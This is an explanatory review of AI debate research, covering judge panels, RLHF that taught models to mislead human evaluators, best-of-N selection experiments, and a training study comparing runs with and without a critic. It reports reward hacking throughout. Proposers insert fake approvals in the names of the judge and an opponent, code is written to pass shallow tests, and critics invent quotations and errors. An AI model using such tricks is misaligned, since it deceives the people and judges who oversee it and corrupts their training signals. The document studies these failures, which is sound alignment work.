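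The second half of the title is too sweeping. With no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models started with far more correct answers than people did, so they had less to gain. Among models instructed to adopt true or false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, but a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

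### When a panel of judges helps

If individual judges are unreliable, a developer could ask several and take a majority vote. For three judges who each have probability $p$ of being right, and whose errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2(3-2p).$$

If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and err independently, their majority vote is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This is higher than $p$ when the judges are better than chance and lower when they are worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested majority voting after its experiments were over by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after the debate. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the panel members were right about 59% of the time, for which the formula gives 63%. The two results agree well, but 72 panels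 are too few to establish that the judges' errors are independent.

Judges' errors are correlated when a question misleads most people in the same way. In an invented example, the judges in two groups are each right 60% of the time. In the first group, every judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question. In the second, every judge has a 75% chance on 70% of questions and a 25% chance on the other 30%, which are misleading.

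| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 7 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| Shared errors, all questions | 60% | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| Shared errors, misleading questions | 25% | 16% | 7% | 0% |

When judges share errors, a larger panel still looks better on average, but it becomes almost certain to be wrong on the misleading questions. The detective story with 29% accuracy is a real example. If seven people each had a 29% chance of being right, their majority would be right only about 11% of the time. A debater trained against the panel would gain by steering toward such questions, much as it would with judges who all believe that 91 is prime.

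Weighting votes by confidence raised the human panels' accuracy to 65.3%, a gain of two panels out of 72. It could help there because confident participants were more often right. It probably would not have helped in the detective debates, where the most confident participants were right less than half the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 127 people read a debate and then discussed the question in small groups. Their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but they became more confident. Discussion can also make judges' errors less independent, because people who are outnumbered may give in.

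In experiments with language models, judges on panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time when they were in the minority and 8% of the time when they were in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing voting panels from three copies to seven produced no significant improvement.

Panels of different models did better. After discussion, the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse judges also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas explain the difference. The researchers did not test independent voting by diverse models, which seems the most promising way to keep errors from coinciding.

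### Training against human approval

None of these experiments trained a model to win human verdicts. In the closest study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models without an opponent and then tested whether people could still judge their answers.

One task used questions about long stories from the same collection as the 2023 debates. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, one that predicted human judgments of arguments about such questions and one that predicted general preferences from a website where people compare chatbot responses. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story.

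Training made people approve the model's answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points with the first reward and 9.4 with the second, but barely improved the answers. The rate of false acceptance, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, increased sharply:

| Reward used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments about stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
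| General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. The trained models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent arguments for wrong answers.

In the second task, programming, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators in a pilot averaged 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. False acceptance rose by 18.3 points. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

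The evaluators were short of time, and the models were small by current standards. More importantly for debate, the experiment had no critic to expose invented quotations or supply an input that made a program fail. It therefore can't show whether a critic trained on the same kind of approval would correct such errors or add errors of its own.

This result shows that a model can learn to mislead people without receiving a reward from them directly. The model optimized against an imitation of human judgment and found weaknesses that people shared. The transfer from language models to people in the detective debates supports the same conclusion.

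None of these four studies trained debaters on human verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews three experiments that trained debaters and doesn't mention human verdicts as the reward in any of them. Cost is an obvious obstacle. At the $4.50 and 15 minutes that Liu and colleagues allowed for each participant, 100,000 verdicts would cost $450,000 and take 25,000 hours. Training a reward model on fewer verdicts would be cheaper but would add that model's errors to the human ones.

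## What best-of-N selection shows about optimization pressure

Selecting among a model's outputs with best-of-N sampling is a cheaper way to study a verdict reward than training the model. Training would start to make the selected outputs more common, so an experimenter can see beforehand what a judge rewards.

### Selecting for persuasiveness

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used selection to test whether more persuasive debaters help or mislead a judge. As in the 2023 debates between people, the debaters were assigned answers, the judge couldn't see the story, and software verified quotations, but here language models argued both sides, over three rounds.

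The researchers made debaters more persuasive in two ways. With best-of-N, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of a speech, and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the one it rated most likely to win. The opponent's speech had not been written yet, so GPT-4-Turbo compared each version with the placeholder "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." With critique refinement, another model suggested improvements, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful suggestion, and the debater rewrote the speech. Applying these methods to four language models produced 20 debaters, which the researchers rated in a tournament the way chess players are rated.

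Higher-rated debaters won more often whichever answer they defended, but their advantage was larger when that answer was right. When each debater faced a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating. With best-of-16 debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The human result is encouraging because GPT-4-Turbo selected the speeches, so debaters optimized against one judge still helped a different one.

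In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. But the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the model judge in this comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge like that will be right about half the time whatever the protocol's merits, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases.

Persuasiveness probably tracked the truth here because stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and a story usually offers better quotations for the right answer than for the wrong one. Judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotation tool and left only arguments. They were more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so free argument helped the wrong side. The researchers accept that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

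Hiding the text also made debate look more useful than it was elsewhere. On nine of ten question sets where nothing was hidden, GPT-4 did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, either. In the training that developers have in mind, the judge can often see the whole problem but cannot solve it, which is closer to these failures than to the reading task.

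A second obstacle is that the debaters' sides are assigned, so selection can improve only the judge's accuracy, not any model's answers. Selecting each speech against a stand-in also does not account for how a real opponent would reply.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment ran a selection experiment that measures what training is supposed to improve, the proposer's accuracy. For each question, the researchers built a tree of possible debates:

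1. The debater model wrote 50 solutions.
2. It wrote 50 critiques of each solution.
3. It wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. A weaker model judged the debates by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct.

The judge's score was the probability it gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The full tree took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus $3 for judging.

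With every debate scored, the researchers could calculate the effect of any amount of selection without sampling again. Rank $N$ solutions from the lowest score ($r=1$) to the highest ($r=N$), and draw $n$ of them at random, allowing repeats. The best draw has rank $r$ or lower only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $(r/N)^n$. Subtracting the probability that all the draws rank below $r$ leaves the probability that best-of-$n$ selects the solution of rank $r$:

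$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the top solution is chosen about 18% of the time, compared with 2% without selection. One of the top five is chosen 65% of the time, and one from the bottom half only 0.1% of the time.

Critiques are ranked in reverse, because the critic's goal is a low score from the judge. The calculation first averages the judge's scores across each solution's critiques, giving the most damaging critiques more weight. That average becomes the solution's value, and the proposer's selection then favors the solutions with the highest values. The proposer and critic can be given different amounts of selection, which ordinary self-play does not allow. If there is a rebuttal, the proposer selects its best reply to each critique before the critic's selection begins.

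A small invented example has two solutions with four critiques each. The first four columns of numbers are the judge's scores.

| Solution | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C | Critique D | Value, no critic selection | Value, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Without selection among critiques, the wrong solution has the higher value. Best-of-2 puts 44% of the weight on the most damaging critique, and the correct solution moves ahead because one critique in four identified the wrong solution's flaw. If the labels were swapped, so that the critique that scored 0.1 was a false accusation against the correct solution, the same selection would move the wrong solution ahead.

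### Which tasks and models

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sets. Ten were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The rest were puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the grid puzzles described above, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as debater and Qwen3.6-35B as judge. The researchers repeated it with two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12B.

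The experiment used questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, because selection can improve accuracy only when some solutions are right and others are wrong. A second set of 30 questions, drawn at random from those that Sonnet sometimes but not always solved, gave broadly the same results.

The prompts forbade the critic from conceding that a solution was correct, and the proposer from conceding in its rebuttal that it was wrong. Any critique of a correct solution was therefore spurious by design. A critic trained on $1-r$ is in a similar position, though here instructions rather than rewards produced the behavior.

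### Selecting against the judge alone

Without a critic, the results depended on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, going from one proposer sample to best-of-20 raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the judge's approval rose while the proposer's accuracy fell. This is the kind of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, and it appeared after only modest selection.

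Adding a critic removed the overfitting on LiveCodeBench. The judge approved fewer solutions, but the ones it scored highest were more often correct. A critic had a similar effect on the Lean proofs. At the strongest selection, some of the accuracy curves with a critic had started to bend downward. This may be an early sign that the proposer was learning to produce solutions that get past a critic, as well as correct ones. But the curves are noisiest there, because best-of-20 gives most of the weight to a handful of solutions.

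A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, whereas removing rebuttals from the untrained debates in *When does debate help a weak judge?* left the judges' scores essentially unchanged. But the two experiments measure different things, and a rebuttal can change which of 50 solutions the judge likes best without changing many yes-or-no verdicts.

On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the judge's approval. Arcadia Alignment doesn't establish why. It may be because disputes over Lean often concern facts the judge can't look up, such as whether a named lemma exists in the standard library. The proposer speaks last, so an insistence that the lemma exists goes unanswered, and only running the proof would settle the dispute.

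### More text or better criticism?

Debates with critiques and rebuttals use far more text than a solution alone, so the gains could have come from extra computation. To test this, the researchers had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest full debate, then selected among them without a critic.

The extra thinking made the proposer more accurate on all three task sets. On two of them, however, selecting against the judge still led to overfitting. Debate did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on Lean, where the proposer seems to gain more from a long, uninterrupted chain of reasoning. For a developer working on formal proofs, these results are a reason to spend the budget on the proposer. (Such a developer could also run the proof checker and do without a judge.)

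When the Qwen judge could reason before ruling on LiveCodeBench, with eight verdicts averaged for each debate, the main change was that selection without a critic produced more accurate solutions. Some of the original overfitting therefore came from making the judge answer in a single word. The critic and rebuttal still provided more useful information than the judge's own reasoning, which is unsurprising when a stronger model writes them.

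### A fixed critic did as well as an optimized one

The most unexpected result was that once the debate included a critic, selecting its most damaging critiques with best-of-10 made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three task sets. Selecting the best rebuttals made almost no difference either. In these experiments, nearly all the benefit of debate came from having a critique at all.

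This challenges, but does not refute, the idea that debate works because the two sides push each other to improve. Selecting a few of the 50 critiques makes the estimates noisier, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. On LiveCodeBench, stronger critics seemed to help slightly when the debate included rebuttals, and to make no difference or do harm when it didn't, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure. The questions may also have been too easy for a better critic to add much, since accuracy on two task sets was already close to its ceiling with a critic and a rebuttal. Arcadia Alignment suggests that an optimized critic may start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit the fixed one. Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about frozen critics in actual training.

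A follow-up comment on the experiment offers another explanation. Sampling more critiques gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution holds up, and it also lets one pick the most damaging attack. The comment reports a large benefit from averaging and hardly any from picking, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. This affects how to read the null result, because the "fixed" critic in the tree is an average over 50 critiques of each solution. In the training method described earlier, each alternative solution leads to a single continuation of the debate, so its reward depends on what the critic happens to write in that one continuation. A fixed critic could look weaker there simply because its signal is noisier.

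The effect also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. On five of the ten programming problems, selecting stronger critiques raised the proposer's accuracy, mainly because these critiques gave a numerical counterexample. On one problem, about buying factory machines as cheaply as possible, selection lowered accuracy. Even the strongest critique of a wrong program for this problem didn't include an input that broke it. The critic worked through a supposed counterexample and concluded that the program handled it correctly.

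One of the successes is less reassuring than it looks. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with several arms, and the proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer. Two critiques tested the formula on a network with two arms of one step each, for which it gives 6. The calculation in the first critique also gave 6, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. The calculation in the second gave 4, the critique called the formula wrong, and the score fell to zero.

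The right number is 5, since one step reaches the first end and crossing to the other takes four more on average. Both critiques were wrong, and selection favored the one whose mistake happened to contradict the formula. This helped because the formula was wrong. The same mistake would have helped the critic just as much if the formula had been correct, and a judge that answers in one word has no space to redo the calculation.

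### How far selection can stand in for training

Best-of-20 uses about as many samples as one training step might, and training takes many steps. Arcadia Alignment argues that selection still applies meaningful pressure because it acts on the outputs directly, while one training step barely changes them. The judge's approval typically rose by more than 20 points during selection, and the overfitting on LiveCodeBench is evidence that the pressure was strong enough to expose errors in the judge. The researchers expect the direction of a curve to carry over to training better than its height, partly because Gao and colleagues found similar curves for selection and training. They add that this correspondence is less straightforward with two players.

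They also describe a positive result under selection as necessary, but not sufficient, for a protocol to work in training. "Necessary" seems too strong, because training can teach a critic to find flaws it could not find before, whereas selection can only choose from what the critic already writes. A protocol could therefore fail under selection but still work in training if the critic improves.

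The experiment differs from a real training run in several ways. Training would probably use a judge that reasons before it rules. The experiment's judge did not, because with eight votes many solutions would tie, and the selection method needs a finer score to rank them. To save money, the researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics therefore searched for flaws in public and often raised several false ones before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them by then. A trained critic with a private scratchpad might be more helpful, or might just be better at concealing that it had found nothing. The researchers did not test how much the results depend on the wording of the prompts. The 28 questions are also too few to support general claims about programming, puzzles or proofs.

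Selection also treats each question separately. In training, rewarding a trick on one question changes the weights and makes the trick more likely on every other question. For example, Wen and colleagues' models learned to write programs that were harder to read. The tree can show that a particular misleading critique beats a particular solution, but it can't show a critic learning that the same sort of critique works on almost every question.

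Best-of-$n$ seldom finds rare tricks, for the same reason. It can make an output at most $n$ times as common as before, because a trick can't win unless it appears in one of the $n$ draws. If a critic invents a convincing false trace once in 10,000 critiques, best-of-10 raises the rate to no more than one in 1,000, and 50 draws from the critic will contain no such trace 99.5% of the time. Training has no such limit, since each update starts from the probabilities the previous update produced. A trick that doubles in frequency 13 times goes from one critique in 10,000 to about four in five.

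## The Google DeepMind experiment on training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues saw a trick spread in much this way when they trained a model on a judge's verdicts. Their experiment, published in August 2026, compares training with and without a critic on the same kind of mathematics problem. They believe it is the first to show that a critic reduces judge exploitation when highly capable models train on tasks they haven't already mastered. The critic helped only after they restricted how much it could write.

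### Four kinds of training run

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed frozen. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of the problems for training, and the accuracy figures below come from the other half.

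On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted this arrangement because they expect developers to use each generation of models to supervise the next.

| Run | What the model writes | Source of the reward | Share of each batch that trains solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | Solution | Judge, average of eight votes | All |
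| Debate | Solution, critique | Judge, average of eight votes | About half |
| Debate with rebuttal | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Judge, average of eight votes | About a third |
| Verifiable reward | Solution | Answer checker | All |

The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. This makes verdicts easy to score but removes part of the advantage debate is supposed to have. A critic who exposes a faulty step has not shown that the answer is wrong, so a careful judge may still have to solve the problem.

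The judge's instructions also told it to ignore persuasive language and to watch for citations of theorems that don't exist. In debates, they added that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, declined steadily.

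The proposer's instructions mentioned a judge and an opponent named Bob, and it learned to add remarks in their names approving its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also wrote in a very authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next.

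But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the right answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The proposer's text continues long after it reaches 128. In it, Bob can't find any flaws, the judge finds the logic clean, and the proposer predicts an "easy win." The real judge accepted the answer. It didn't notice that its own summary of the argument has the secretary typing letter 9 last, while the solution has letter 9 typed first.

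The judge's behavior changed over the run even though its weights didn't. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. It began to repeat the proposer's steps and accept claims the proposer had not justified.

### What changed when a critic joined

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The proposer's accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and held there. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks seen in the baseline.

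| Reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the verifiable reward:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx0.45.$$

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting plateau more important than the two extra points, and for practical purposes they are right. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks. Training for too long made the baseline model worse but did little harm in these debate runs.

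Two of their examples show the critic and judge at their best. In one, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It derived a lower limit for one of the factors and assumed the factor could reach it. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that it can't, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. The proposer's answer was about 15.86 and the right one is about 15.97, so a judge that checked only for plausibility might well have accepted the wrong answer. In the other example, the critic claimed there was a decisive error in how a correct solution treated a special case. The judge worked through that case too and accepted the solution.

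Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

Training on the reward $1-r$ produced the same adversarial critic regardless of its instructions. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest evidence against the proposer.

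Irving and colleagues had worried that self-play might cycle between honesty and lying. To test this, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later points in the same run. Later critics beat the same proposer more often during roughly the first 25% of training, and later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither side improved consistently, and no clear cycle appeared. Each comparison spanned at most 5% of the run, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

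### How firm is the two-point gain?

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, treating every scored answer as independent. They acknowledge that this makes the figure overconfident, because several answers may belong to the same question, and a hard question tends to get several wrong answers. If there were eight answers per question with a correlation of 0.5, and the two methods were tested on different questions, the probability would drop to about 92%.

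The method for locating peaks may also favor debate. It picks the stretch of each run with the highest accuracy and estimates the peak from the same answers, so a lucky stretch counts as a high peak. The published intervals imply that each baseline run's peak is based on about 3,200 scored answers and each debate run's on about 1,600. Debate's estimates are therefore noisier, and its long plateau provides more chances for a lucky stretch.

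A rough calculation shows that this could matter. If a debate run had 20 separate readings at the same true accuracy, the best would overstate it by about 2.0 points on average. If a baseline run had only five near its peak, the best would overstate it by about 0.9. The difference would account for half of debate's advantage. (The numbers of readings are invented.)

The comparison pools three baseline runs, which differ only in their random seeds, and four debate runs. Three of the debate runs have different word limits for the critic, and the fourth has a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues checked that the debate runs behaved similarly and varied about as much as the baseline runs, which makes the pooling reasonable. But seven training runs are still a small sample.

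The 45% figure is even less certain, because it also depends on a single run with the verifiable reward. Varying only that run's peak across its 95% interval would give a recovered share between about 34% and 66%.

None of these problems would explain why the baseline's accuracy fell after its peak while debate's held steady.

### Slower learning as a rival explanation

The debate runs also differed from the baseline in two other ways that could explain the result. Training two players at once was less stable, so Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to a quarter of the baseline's. Also, only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Both changes slow the proposer's learning, including how quickly it learns to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues report no baseline run at the lower learning rate.

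If what a model has learned depends on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, a whole debate run provides as much training as the first quarter of an equally long baseline run, or the first eighth if debate's smaller share of the batch also reduces learning proportionally. Impersonation in the baseline reached 90% when the run was 30% complete. If the baseline had learned four times more slowly, it would have reached that level at 120% of the run's length, after training had ended.

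Slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A slower baseline should go through the same stages later, including the fall in accuracy. Debate's proposer had largely stopped improving by 40% of the way through its run and kept its accuracy until the end. On the same rough scale, that period corresponds to 10% to 25% of the baseline's run, when impersonation was probably already spreading. Debate's higher peak also suggests that it didn't just follow the baseline's path more slowly, though a lower learning rate alone can raise a peak.

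Debates with a weakened judge, described below, provide some further evidence, because the judge's MCC was more stable with a rebuttal than with a critique alone. If both kinds of debate used the same learning rate, the rate can't explain the difference. But adding a rebuttal also reduces the share of the batch that trains solutions from a half to a third, which might explain some of it.

Slower learning probably accounts for some of the delay, but these results can't show how much. A baseline trained with a quarter of the learning rate and half the batch size would show this. Plotting accuracy against how far the model has moved from its starting point, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models, would also help by allowing slow and fast runs to be compared at the same distance.

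The answer matters to developers because debate takes more steps to reach its peak and complicates the software. The proposer and critic also share one set of weights, so they may interfere with each other's learning, and giving each its own weights would double the memory required. A slow baseline that worked nearly as well would be a much simpler remedy.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

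In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate because its critiques grew much longer and the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues add in their accompanying post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The likely reason is that nearly every solution then earned the same low reward.

They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

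All three limits prevented the collapse. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Even with limits, Kenton and colleagues found critiques that alleged a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw and demanded a ruling against the proposer. They describe this as apparent judge exploitation by the critic and say it doesn't inspire confidence.

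The positive result therefore holds for debates whose rules the researchers had adjusted to stop one kind of exploitation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. They don't claim that 150 words is a general threshold. A different judge might need a tighter limit, and a more capable critic might do more damage within the same limit.

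A developer could notice the collapse without knowing any correct answers, because a critic that wins almost every debate leaves the proposer's reward close to zero. Milder exploitation would be harder to notice, because if the critic won 40% of debates, the developer couldn't tell from the reward how many of those wins the critic deserved.

The limit also has a drawback. The critic in the product example needed only a few sentences to identify the flaw, but a subtle error in a long program or research report might take pages to explain. A critic that can't explain the error within the limit may do better with a short accusation. Kenton and colleagues would prefer rules that allow fuller explanations, or a judge strong enough not to need the limit.

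### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To see when a rebuttal helps, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems by itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

With this judge, debates with a rebuttal had the most stable MCC and the highest proposer accuracy, followed by debates without one and then the baseline. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge in critique-only debates. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, apparently because the critique alone already kept its performance steady.

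The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's, but with a rebuttal it declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. This fits the earlier point that the order of the rewards matters more than the judge's accuracy, since a falling MCC is a sign that the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is shrinking.

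The judge was easily swayed, and when the proposer had no reply, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote its accusations in capitals. The real flaws it found were usually copying mistakes.

Once the proposer could reply, it also started using capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttal may help with invented quotations in particular, because the proposer can deny writing the words and the judge can check the solution. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiment, a rebuttal made the results worse on formal proofs, where the judge often couldn't look up the disputed facts.

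### Debaters with instructions to deceive

In another set of runs, the prompt instructed the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem correctly in private, choosing a subtle mistake that would change the final answer, and hiding that mistake in an otherwise careful solution. At first the proposer complied, often clumsily. It sometimes gave an answer that its own work didn't support, and once revealed to the judge that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer."

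Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the normal peak under each protocol. Kenton and colleagues could not distinguish the proposer's behavior late in training from that of a proposer given the ordinary prompt. Their explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win than obeying the instruction.

The baseline recovered too, so the recovery isn't an advantage specific to debate. Debate's advantage was again that the judge remained more reliable afterward. With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also ran debates in which both sides had deceptive instructions. The critic learned to invent arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. Verdicts became less accurate, but the proposer's peak accuracy roughly matched that of ordinary debates. This is a trained example of what the three-answer game suggested, that a proposer can improve even when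 the critic is dishonest and often misleads the judge.

In the baseline, the proposer with deceptive instructions exploited the weakened judge more slowly than the ordinary proposer did. Kenton and colleagues think the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its prompt. By then its rewards were already high, so exploiting the judge could raise them less. A later decline in accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that the protocol protects the judge better.

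This was a mild test of alignment, as the researchers acknowledge. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt. The runs don't show what would happen to a model that had acquired a habit of deception in earlier training, or one that behaved well only while being watched.

### Tricks that work on every problem

Models usually do better on the problems they trained on than on new ones. This gap in reward was large with the verifiable reward and much smaller with a judge, both in the baseline and in debate.

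Kenton and colleagues then repeated the runs with only 20% of the training problems. Everything happened sooner, including judge exploitation in the baseline. With the verifiable reward, the model improved faster on its training problems but ended up worse on new ones. The baseline's reward also generalized slightly less well than before.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. In the secretary problem, for example, counting the possible piles correctly helps with a few similar problems, but a note saying that Bob has found no flaws can go at the end of any solution. Memorization may also contribute, since a model that sees the same problems repeatedly can learn their final answers, and the verifiable reward depends only on those answers. They say they don't yet understand the gap in the main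 runs.

If tricks generalize this easily, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could teach the model a trick it then uses everywhere. Removing most of those problems might not prevent this. Comparing rewards on training problems and new problems, a common check for overfitting, would also fail to detect it, because both rewards would rise together. Selection experiments can't reveal the effect either, because they treat each question separately.

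### Simpler remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler changes that did not involve a critic, which helps show whether debate was needed.

In the first, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to pass. Instead, the proposer exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. Comparing pairs trained the proposer more efficiently toward whatever the judge preferred, and correctness was only part of that. When both solutions are wrong, one still gets the full reward, which must be for something other than correctness. This was a preliminary test without held-out problems.

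The second change required the proposer to write short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics. Limiting the length of the solution seems to have hurt accuracy, although a length limit on the critic seems to have helped.

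### Paying the critic for the truth

The critic's reward leveled off fairly early in the main runs, but the side experiment described earlier suggests that the critic had not reached the limit of its ability. In that experiment, it could learn to classify solutions but made slow progress at getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict.

Convincing the judge of the truth, which is the task an honest critic would have, is harder than the critic's usual task because it includes defending correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think that pointing out mistakes, or finding the judge's blind spots, is considerably easier to learn than getting a judge to adopt the truth, and that this limits how much debate can achieve. This may partly explain why debate did not do as well as the verifiable reward, though they have no firm explanation for that. The result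 also makes it less likely that a better reward for the critic would be enough on its own, because the critic apparently had knowledge that it could not get this judge to accept.

### Does the critic have to keep learning?

Kenton and colleagues also tried debates with a frozen critic, which did no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. Arcadia Alignment found almost the opposite under best-of-N selection, where a prompted critic raised the proposer's accuracy about as much as an optimized one.

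Different amounts of optimization could explain part of the disagreement. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together give the proposer a single fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimization to find the flaws in any such source. Best-of-20 is weak optimization, with a KL divergence of only about 2, and may not have been enough to expose the prompted critic's flaws.

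But if that explanation were right, a frozen critic should have helped until the proposer learned to get around it. The result was no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic may have contributed little from the start. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably met that condition in the selection experiment, where the judge was much weaker. The Gemini model was slightly worse than its judge at solving problems when training began, so an untrained critic of similar ability might not have met it.

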